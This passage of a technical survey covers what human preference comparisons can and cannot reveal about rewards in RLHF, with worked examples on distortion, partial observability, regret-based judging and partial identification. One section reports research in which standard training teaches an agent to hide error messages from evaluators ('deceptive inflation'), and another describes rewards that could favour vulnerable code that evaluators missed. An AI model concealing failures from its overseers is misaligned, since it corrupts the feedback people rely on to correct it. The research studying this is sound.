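| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Against the short summary, for example, two groups prefer medium by 1 and one prefers short by 3, and the two mild preferences produce slightly more votes than the one strong preference.

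With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, DPO gives the medium summary 33.6% of the time and each of the others 33.2%. That error is small, but it grows as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the medium summary 36% of the time, while the policy that maximises the penalised average reward would give it less than 2% of the time.

None of the earlier tests of the Bradley–Terry model would detect this. The short and long summaries split their comparisons 50–50, so a single reward fits all three choice probabilities exactly.

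Pairwise comparisons cannot identify where each group's zero lies. They therefore cannot support the argument that the medium summary is a fair compromise because it gives everyone 1 while each alternative gives two groups 0.

### How much average reward a method can lose

If no method can always find the best average, the next thing to ask is how far it can fall short. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall with a ratio called distortion:

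highest average reward of any permitted policy / average reward of the policy the method finds.

The distortion of a method is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations, given unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half the attainable average. Each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness, s (written β by Gölz and colleagues). At s = 5, a person picks a response with reward 1 over one with reward 0 with probability 99.3%.

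They prove that with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

K rises with sharpness, from 1.08 at s = 1 to 2.53 at s = 5 and 5.00 at s = 10, because near-deterministic choices show which response a person prefers but little about how strongly. When sharpness is low, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of possible gaps, so win rates track average rewards closely.

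The proof uses an example with one valuable response among many. With s = 5, suppose 2.47% of people value a special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 97.53% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a method can only guess which response is special. The special response has an average reward of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for any other response, a ratio of 2.53.

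If each person makes several comparisons, a method that uses patterns within each person's choices might find the special response. The lower bound still applies to any method that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability when a majority prefers each of the other responses to it. Standard reward fitting and Nash learning both do this when no divergence limit binds.

| Method | No divergence limit | With a divergence limit |
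|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | K | K |
| Standard reward fitting and DPO | More than K and at most K²; at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee, although it ignores the strength of preferences. The reason is that its policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines, which shows that for any two policies π₁ and π₂,

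P(π₁ beats π₂) − 1/2 ≤ s × [¼ × average reward of π₁ − ℓ × average reward of π₂],

where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s. Let π₁ be the Nash policy and π₂ the best policy. The left side is at least zero, so the best average is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash average, and 1/(4ℓ) equals K.

This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't ensure that Nash learning gives the right result in a particular case. Without a divergence limit, Nash learning would always give the harmful response in the 70/30 example and the medium summary in the other example.

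The ratio also depends on where we set zero for each person's rewards, which is a convention. To fit the 70/30 example into the range from 0 to 1, we can divide all rewards by 11 and set s = 11. If the alternative is worth 10/11 to everyone, choosing the wrong response gives a ratio of 1.3. If each person's less preferred option is worth 0 instead, the ratio is 4.3. The choices and reward gaps are the same in both versions. A distortion bound is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how much anyone loses.

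#### Sampling and the reference model

The exponential result for reward fitting requires a large mismatch between the responses evaluators see and those the policy can give. Suppose s = 10 and there are three responses, U, V and W. Almost everyone values U at 0.1, V at 0 and W at 1, but one person in 5,000 values V at 1 and both U and W at 0. The average reward of U is then about 500 times that of V.

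Both U and V nearly always lose to W, but V loses slightly less often because a few people love it. If the trainer draws W 30,000 times as often as U or V, those comparisons dominate the fit and V gets a higher reward than U. This matters only if the policy can't move to W. Suppose the reference model almost never gives W and splits the rest of its probability equally between U and V. A divergence limit of log 2 then lets the policy move almost entirely to V, but not to W.

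Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the reference model causes the exponential growth in distortion. In a representative case, reward fitting with a cap on extreme rewards has distortion that grows roughly in proportion to s × B, where B limits the log-ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of s, which is the best possible rate.

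This result makes the standard method look much safer for projects that compare responses generated by the reference model. It is less reassuring for projects that reuse comparisons of other models' responses, and it doesn't remove the loss that K describes.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues add an assumption under which pooled data do identify the order of average rewards. They first explain what the standard fit estimates when each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's individual weights. Each person counts in that average in proportion to the average value of p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of choosing one response over the other. People who choose almost at random therefore count the most, and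 those who nearly always have a clear preference count little.

Suppose responses differ only in how much humour they contain, and the differences have a standard deviation of one unit. If 70% of people value each unit at 1 and 30% value it at −10, people in the first group count for 0.207 each and people in the second for 0.039. The fitted weight is therefore proportional to

0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.039 × 10 ≈ +0.03,

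so training makes the model funnier, although the true average weight is −2.3. A person with a taste ten times as strong has only about twice the influence, 0.39 against 0.21. Aouad and colleagues say that the influence of the strongest tastes shrinks to zero. In this example it levels off at about 0.40 instead, because even people with very strong tastes are unsure about pairs that hardly differ.

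Their remedy assumes that tastes are symmetric around the average, so a deviation in one direction is as common as the same deviation in the other. If two responses have the same average reward, the deviations cancel and evaluators split 50–50 between them. Raising one response's average raises its win rate, so the response with the higher average reward always wins a majority.

For instance, if half of people prefer A to B by 3 and half prefer B to A by 1, the average gap is 1 and each person's gap is 2 away from that average. A wins 61% of the time, so a standard fit correctly puts A ahead but estimates the gap as 0.45 instead of 1. When a model has to fit many pairs with the same few weights, errors in the size of the gap can distort the weights and reverse the order of other pairs.

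The sign estimator avoids this by ignoring the sizes. It finds the reward whose order agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, much as Manski's method did for noise that varied between pairs. The number of agreements changes in jumps, so Aouad and colleagues replace each jump with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the features vary enough, the method recovers the relative sizes of the average weights but not their overall scale. It therefore suits a trainer who fixes the divergence limit instead of β. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, as with Manski's method.

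#### Symmetry and the 70/30 example

The 70/30 population is far from symmetric. Its average is −2.3, so 70% of people are 3.3 above the average and 30% are 7.7 below it. The response wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as the standard fit and rank it above the alternative.

The comparisons don't reveal this, because a population in which everyone gains 0.047 is symmetric and produces the same win rate. Comparisons that vary the features widely could in principle reveal the asymmetry, but they would also reveal enough about the distribution of tastes to estimate the average directly.

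Economists often assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric. This assumption may be reasonable for preferences about length or tone. It is harder to defend for responses that most people find mildly useful and a few find deeply offensive or dangerous, and these are the responses for which the average matters most.

#### Tests on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, which other researchers had built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini took on each persona and gave its probability of preferring one response over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Aouad and colleagues fitted a set of feature weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of these weights as the truth. They then drew individual choices and tried to recover the average from them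 without imposing symmetry.

With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the standard fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The standard fit put 12% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used each evaluator's identity to sort people into two, three or five types. Its advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas.

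The ordering error is the more useful measure, since even an estimate 63° off ordered 88% of pairs correctly. The results suggest that the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But a language model simulated the 200 people, and real people may object more strongly to some responses. The researchers also compared estimated rewards without training a policy on them.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well on average over everyone and still do poorly for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a service that has some information about its users, such as their settings, and can give different users different policies. Their algorithm uses one comparison per person and achieves the bound K for every group on a list at the same time, measured against the best single policy for that group.

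The trainer could run Nash learning separately for each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would split the data up to 2ⁿ ways for n groups. The new algorithm instead keeps a policy for each group, combines those that apply to a user, and updates them after that user's choice. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

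Brodkey and colleagues also prove that knowing a user's groups doesn't improve the worst-case factor if membership is unrelated to preferences. Knowing them helps when members of a group want similar things. Apart from sampling error, a group's loss is at most K − 1 times the gap between what members would get from their individual favourite policies and what they would get from the best single policy for the group. With s = 5 and a gap of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.03. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the divergence limit permits it, the loss is zero.

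The algorithm was tested on one comparison per person, simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Because the comparisons were simulated, the test shows the value of knowing the groups but doesn't check the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### The limits of reweighting

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that shows why a trainer without such information would find it difficult to correct the average by giving some comparisons more weight. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the trained model picks between two responses with the probabilities its fitted reward predicts. If the same choices come up in use as in training, everyone's expected reward is the same as if a randomly chosen evaluator made each decision. The only property of the data that affects this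 result is the share of evaluators who chose each response.

Reweighting the pairs cannot recover how strongly people feel. The 70/30 example has only one pair, so reweighting has no effect. In the summary example, every set of weights on the pairs gives the same fit.

Giving some evaluators' labels more weight could work, but only if the trainer already knew most of the answer. To bring the fitted gap in the 70/30 example down to −2.3, each minority label would have to count about 16 times as much as each majority label. To set that weight, the trainer would need to know who was in the minority and how much they stood to lose. The same people might need a different weight on the next prompt.

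Wojtowicz and colleagues show that letting a random person decide can lose almost all of the best attainable average when a small group feels strongly and the majority leans slightly the other way. They didn't generally find this pattern in four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and the rule lost only a limited share of the best attainable average there. However, they estimated each person's rewards from that person's own choices, and a modest number of choices cannot distinguish a strong dislike from an extreme one.

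## Checking what evaluators' choices say about what they want

Besides making the random errors considered so far, evaluators can be wrong about what a response contains, or judge it by a different standard from the one the trainer assumes. Suppose every evaluator values a correct answer at 2 more than an incorrect one, and A is incorrect while B is correct. If evaluators think A has an 85% chance of being correct and B a 50% chance, they expect A's reward to be higher by 0.35 × 2 = 0.70. They then choose A about 2/3 of the time, as in the running example, although A's true reward is 2 lower than B's. Evaluators who understood both responses perfectly and preferred A by 0.70 would choose A just as often.

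### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in its most general form. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. In the running example, at least three explanations predict the same choices:

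- The rewards of A, B and C are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and evaluators tend to choose the higher one.
- The rewards are −1.39, −0.69 and 0, and evaluators tend to choose the lower one.
- All the rewards are zero, and evaluators choose out of habit.

Earlier sections ruled out the last two by assuming an increasing link function. No comparison could have tested that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as researchers often do when several fit, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the correct reward and planner, a short program can compute the person's behaviour. Another short program can turn that behaviour into an explanation with zero reward and a planner that always produces the same behaviour. This explanation is therefore never much more complex than the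 correct one. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second explanation above, also adds very little complexity.

They also argue, without proof, that the correct explanation is longer than the empty one because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and each product.

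The argument partly depends on the programming language, since in a contrived language the correct explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They also consider two ways to identify the planner:

- *Ask people which of their choices were mistakes.* They reply that people's judgments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.
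- *Treat apparent biases as the best use of limited time and computation.* They reply that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

One proposal is to add a few explicit assumptions about what people want and how they err. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption of this kind because it treats every error as random.

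### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the logistic noise but lets evaluators see only part of what a system did. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that comparisons with this noise determine the best policy if evaluators see everything, but evaluators who see only part compare expected rewards, given their beliefs about what they didn't see.

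In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Evaluators see only a log of messages. The agent has three options:

- It can stop, for a total reward of 1.
- It can try to install CUDA with normal logging. Success gives a total of 11 and failure gives −4.
- It can try to install CUDA while hiding error messages. Success again gives 11, but failure gives −5, because people dislike the concealment.

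Suppose the installation works half the time. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and evaluators consider the two equally likely, so they value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Agent's plan | True average reward | Average reward as evaluators see it | Average reward under another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
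| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

A standard fit ignores the missing information, so it trains the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If the installation works only 10% of the time, stopping is the best plan. But if evaluators see the log produced by stopping and think there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure, they value stopping at −4.4. Training then favours installing with normal logging, which is worth −2.5, because a visible error at least shows that the agent hid nothing. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, and a policy is best under standard training but not truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that this policy must show at least one of the two problems when compared with a truly best policy that standard training would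 reject.

A trainer who knew the evaluators' beliefs could correct for them, but might still not find the best policy. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If evaluators consider these two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average of the two rewards, which is 11. Both cases could be worth 11, or success with normal logging could be worth 10 and success with errors hidden 12. Comparing logs cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but under the second, shown in the last column, hiding errors is the best plan.

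In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the total rewards that average to zero under the evaluators' beliefs after every possible observation and can be written as changes to the rewards of individual states. Sometimes no change meets both conditions, so no ambiguity remains. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python package. The log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully, so evaluators can't distinguish this from stopping after Python. Other logs determine the value of installing Python and stopping, and the trainer can subtract this from the average over the two outcomes to find the value of installing both.

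Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four settings where standard training had failed. Allowing for the evaluators' beliefs led to the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained in theory, so they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

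### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models evaluators' beliefs about features, because nobody holds a probability for every sequence of events inside a computer. In its model, the true reward is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and evaluators apply the same weights to the features they believe are present.

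In one of their examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator doesn't notice it. Because the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the weight on vulnerabilities affects none of the judgments. The judgments are consistent with a strongly negative or a strongly positive weight, so a reward fitted to them might favour vulnerable code.

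A fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. If the evaluator prefers valid code to the same code with a visible vulnerability 95% of the time, and the sharpness is one, the weight on vulnerabilities is −log 19, or about −2.94. The trainer can then also subtract 2.94 from the reward of the earlier piece, which the evaluator still thinks is safe. More generally, the evaluator's feedback determines the rewards if the true features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples.

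This correction works only if the trainer knows which vulnerability the evaluator missed, and so has another way of finding it. Finding it is hardest when a system is more capable than the people checking it. Lang and Forré weaken the requirement by allowing a broader belief model that includes the true one as a special case. If no ambiguity remains in the broader model, it gives the right rewards even though the trainer doesn't know the true model. However, a broader model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. Lang and Forré suggest building a broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

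### Judging by reward collected or by regret

Evaluators who see and understand everything can still judge it in different ways. Most methods assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour, called segments, by the reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare them by regret. The regret of one step is

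best average total available before the action − best average total available after choosing it,

where the second total includes the reward for the step itself. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a charger. In one segment it takes two steps towards the charger, and in another it takes two steps away. Its total reward is −2 in both, so the collected-reward model predicts an even split. The first segment has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With logistic noise and a sharpness of one, the regret model predicts that the first segment wins 98% of the time.

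#### Which model identifies the best policy

Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of a given length would determine which policies are best. The regret model is identifiable, even if evaluators make no errors. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. So the segments that no other segment beats are optimal, and their actions show what the best policies do.

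The collected-reward model can fail in three ways:

- *Choices without noise.* Suppose a safe action pays 0, while a risky one pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking, because it pays 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would pay −0.5. In both cases, evaluators who judge by collected reward prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their choices don't show whether to take the risk. Evaluators who judge by regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when the prize is 9.
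- *Tasks that can end early.* Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the robot's cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so its best policy is to avoid the charger forever. Segments of equal length all gain the same amount, so no choice changes.
- *Segments of one step.* Choices between single steps contain no information about how much less a later reward should count than an immediate one.

Logistic noise of known sharpness removes the first problem, because the log-odds of evaluators choosing winning over playing safe would then be 11 or 9. Comparing segments of different lengths would remove the second. The regret model requires neither logistic noise nor segments of different lengths, but it assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when a task is beyond their expertise.

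Choices alone cannot show whether evaluators judge by regret or by collected reward. If they judge by regret, a trainer can set each step's reward to the negative of that step's regret, and the collected-reward model then predicts exactly the same choices. For the robot, these rewards would be 0 for each step towards the charger and −2 for each step away. They lead to the right policy until someone moves the charger, after which they still favour the route to the old location. The true reward of −1 per step would favour the shortest route to the new one.

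#### The human experiment

Knox and colleagues could compare the models because they first taught people the rewards. Their subjects learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where the reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and usually slightly negative for each move. The subjects then chose between short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

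The average loss on preferences held back from fitting was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the collected-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. Both models always led to near-optimal policies when there were many training examples, and the regret model did so more often when there were few. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the collected-reward model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than moving at random.

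### Teaching evaluators to follow a model

A trainer could try to make people follow a chosen preference model instead of finding the one they already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar grid tasks in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. All subjects first learned the true rewards. Each experiment compared a control group with groups that the researchers tried to steer towards a particular model.

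They steered people by displaying each segment's collected reward or regret, by training people to calculate it, or by changing only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The display groups had about 40 people each, and the others had 9 or 10.

| Method | Target model | Did choices fit the model better than the control group's? | Did it produce better policies? |
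|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Collected reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Collected reward | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Collected reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question | Collected reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | No clear difference | Yes |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical because the trainer would already need to know the true rewards. Training worked well on the same task, but the regret training didn't carry over to a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. They explain the "No" in the policy column by saying that following a model more closely doesn't help if the model can't identify the best policy.

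Changing the question is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the task with random outcomes, one question was meant to get people to judge how much a path improved the van's prospects, including any luck. Instead, it moved their choices significantly closer to the regret model.

These are small studies of a simple game. When a language model gives a single response, the collected-reward and regret models are largely the same, so the findings matter more for agents that take many steps. The studies still show that people who have learned the same rewards can make different choices just because their instructions differ.

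### Choices without a stable preference

The methods above assume that evaluators have a stable reward to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels have no stable preference behind them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave quite different answers. They divide labels into four types:

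- *Non-attitudes.* The person has no preference but answers anyway.
- *Constructed preferences.* The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.
- *Measurement artefacts.* The task confuses the person, or the person doesn't read carefully.
- *Genuine preferences.*

Their evidence comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, not from pairwise choices. They looked for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

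In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had exactly the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. This classification depends on their judgment of whether the text gave people any basis for a preference. The ratings may also overstate how inconsistent people's pairwise choices are. Someone who rates everything 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday looks inconsistent, but could make the same choice between any two responses on both days.

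People with below-median inconsistency in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did, so the inconsistency was not just random error around a common value. Removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the more consistent people were right, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out highly inconsistent people would improve a trained model.

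One objection is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each person and question, could account for these patterns. The reply is that a label with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. Another objection is that people were not paying attention, and the reply is that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

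### What repeated questions can reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking people the same question at different times, varying the order of the responses and rewording the question without changing its meaning. They also suggest checking whether a person takes a consistent position on related questions.

Asking each evaluator the same question more than once can distinguish populations that pooled data cannot tell apart. Suppose evaluators choose A over B in 2/3 of comparisons, and each evaluator makes the comparison twice, far enough apart to forget the first answer.

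| Population | Share who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 2/3 | 56% |
| One third always choose A and the rest guess | 67% |
| Two thirds always choose A and the rest always choose B | 100% |

People may have a preference even when the share is low. The first row could come from evaluators who slightly prefer A, or from evaluators who don't care and tend to pick the longer response. To tell these apart, the trainer has to vary the feature that might be influencing the evaluators, such as length.

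Position is the easiest feature to vary. Suppose evaluators have no preference between A and B but pick the first response 70% of the time. If A always comes first, its fitted reward is 0.85 higher than B's. If the trainer swaps the order in half the comparisons, A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average log-odds are then zero, so the apparent preference disappears.

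Other failures can leave the answers perfectly consistent, however often the trainer repeats the question:

- *A false belief.* An evaluator who misses a vulnerability will probably miss it again. Finding the error takes an independent check of the code.
- *A different reading of the question.* One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about what they understood, or testing whether questions work differently in different groups.
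- *A different way of judging.* Choices based on regret can be as stable as choices based on collected reward. Knox and colleagues could tell them apart only because they knew the rewards.
- *A reversed planner.* Someone who wants the opposite of what they tend to choose would produce the same choices every time. Only an assumption can rule this out.

A trainer who keeps only the most consistent evaluators will therefore remove many who guess, but keep those who reliably miss the same vulnerability.

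## Computing bounds when several answers fit the data

A trainer who cannot defend an assumption can drop it and report the identified set instead of a single answer. Economists call this partial identification. The set is usually a range, which may still be narrow enough to support a decision.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Charles Manski developed much of the modern approach to partial identification. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he recommends starting with the data alone and adding assumptions step by step, as in the earlier bounds on how often A beats C. One of his examples is survey non-response, which in preference data corresponds to an evaluator skipping a comparison. Suppose 10% of evaluators skip the comparison of A with B, and A wins 60% of the rest. The share of all evaluators who would choose A is then between 54%, if none of the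 skippers would choose it, and 64%, if all of them would. Dropping the skipped comparisons gives a single estimate of 60%, but this assumes that skippers have the same preferences as everyone else.

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) therefore proposes giving readers several estimates, one for each set of assumptions. As early as 1934, Ragnar Frisch showed that when both variables in a regression contain errors, the data confine the slope to a range, and the observed correlations give no reason to prefer one value in that range over another.

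Tamer also describes a top-down way to build the menu, which starts from a complete model, replaces its doubtful parts with alternatives and collects the answers. This is sometimes easier, but it can make the range look too narrow. In the earlier example, where evaluators had not compared A with C, the logistic, normal and Cauchy links predict that A beats C 80.0%, 80.6% and 77.3% of the time. A trainer who tried only these three would report a range of 77.3% to 80.6%, although the full range was 67% to 100%.

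### A response that evaluators never compared

Add a fourth response, D, to the running example. Evaluators have never compared D with anything, and the reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 1, the policy formula multiplies these by the exponentiated rewards. A, B and C contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8, so the policy gives D with probability

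0.1 × exp(r(D)) / [1.8 + 0.1 × exp(r(D))].

Measuring rewards from C, the trainer can calculate a range for each assumption about D:

| Assumption | Reward of D | Policy's probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any value | 0% to 100% |
| D is no better than A | At most 1.39 | 0% to 18.2% |
| D is no better than A and no worse than C | 0 to 1.39 | 5.3% to 18.2% |
| Similar responses have similar rewards | 0.59 to 1.00 | 9.1% to 13.1% |
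| D is exactly as good as B | 0.69 | 10.0% |

The fourth row needs a measure of how different two responses are, and a limit on how much the reward can change per unit of difference. Suppose the limit is 1, and D is 0.8 units from A, 0.5 from B and 1 from C. D's reward must then be between 0.59 and 2.19 to be within 0.8 of A's, between 0.19 and 1.19 to be within 0.5 of B's, and between −1 and 1 to be within 1 of C's. Only values from 0.59 to 1.00 meet all three conditions. If no value met them all, the trainer would know that the limit was wrong.

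Some features of the policy do not depend on D's reward. The probabilities of A, B and C are always in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2, because D's reward only changes their total.

This problem arises when a project reuses comparisons of another model's responses. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the reference model instead generates both responses in every pair, so with unlimited data, evaluators would see every response it can give, including D.

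Rewards based on features can have a similar gap. In an earlier example, accurate, cautious answers beat inaccurate, incautious ones 90% of the time. This determined only the sum of the weights on accuracy and caution, 2.20. If neither weight is negative, an accurate but incautious answer would beat one with neither quality between 50% and 90% of the time. If accuracy also matters at least as much as caution, the range is 75% to 90%.

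A trainer may want to predict choices without assuming that everyone shares a single reward. Manski (2007) does this in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* by finding every mix of people that fits the observed choices and working out what each mix would choose in a new situation. One version assumes only that each person ranks the options without ties. If two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, at least a third must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C. The share who prefer A to C could be anywhere from one third to everyone.

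Assuming only strict preferences allows any win rate for D, because D could come anywhere in each person's order. A second version also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. If D is halfway between A and C on every feature, each person's reward for D is halfway between their rewards for A and C, so they prefer D to C exactly when they prefer A to C. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A to C, so exactly 80% prefer D to C, even though nobody has compared D with C.

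### An average gap when evaluators disagree

We can also compute bounds instead of assuming that all evaluators share the same rewards. Gölz and colleagues study distortion in a setting where each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness. Suppose the sharpness is 5 and A beats B 60% of the time in unlimited pooled data. If everyone had the same reward gap, it would be log(0.6/0.4)/5, or about 0.08. If people's gaps differ, we can use a graph to find what the average gap could be.

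1. *Plot one person.* Put the person's reward gap d on the horizontal axis, from −1 to 1, and the probability of choosing A on the vertical axis. The possible points form the logistic curve σ(5d), which rises from 0.0067 at the left end to 0.9933 at the right.
2. *Mix two kinds of people.* The average gap and the win rate of the mixture are both weighted averages, with the same weights. The mixture is therefore a point on the straight line between two points of the curve.
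3. *Mix any number of people.* The possible points now fill the whole region between such lines. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull of the curve.
4. *Draw a horizontal line at 0.6.* The part of the line inside the region shows every average gap that fits the data.
5. *Find the left end.* The upper left edge of the region is a straight line that starts at the curve's left end and just touches the curve further up, at some gap t. Where they touch, the line and the curve have the same slope:

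   [σ(5t) − 0.0067] / (t + 1) = 5 × σ(5t) × [1 − σ(5t)].

The solution is t = 0.352, and the slope is 0.626. The line reaches a height of 0.6 at −1 + (0.6 − 0.0067)/0.626 = −0.05. The region looks the same when rotated by half a turn, so its lower right edge has the same slope and ends at the top of the curve. That edge reaches a height of 0.6 at 1 − (0.9933 − 0.6)/0.626 = 0.37, which is the right end.

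The average gap is therefore between −0.05 and 0.37, and each value in between is possible for some population. At the lower end, about 70% of people gain 0.35 from A and 30% lose 1. At the upper end, about 54% gain 1 and 46% lose 0.35. The edge from step 5 reaches a gap of zero at a height of 0.633, so A is certain to have the higher average only if it wins more than about 63% of the time.

With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the policy with the highest penalised average reward could give A from 37% to 98% of the time. The policy from a standard fit would give A 69% of the time.

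The convex hull gives the exact limits on the average gap, which is a difference in average rewards. The straight-line bounds that Gölz and colleagues use in their distortion proofs are suited to a ratio of average rewards, and they give a much wider range for the gap, from −0.53 to 0.69.

Stronger assumptions about how people differ narrow the range by different amounts:

| Assumption about each person's gap | Average gap if A wins 60% | A has the higher average if it wins |
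|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any value | Never certain |
| Between −1 and 1 | −0.05 to 0.37 | More than 63% |
| Between −1 and 1, and symmetric around the average | 0.08 to 0.37 | More than 50% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.15 | More than 54% |
| The same for everyone | 0.08 | More than 50% |

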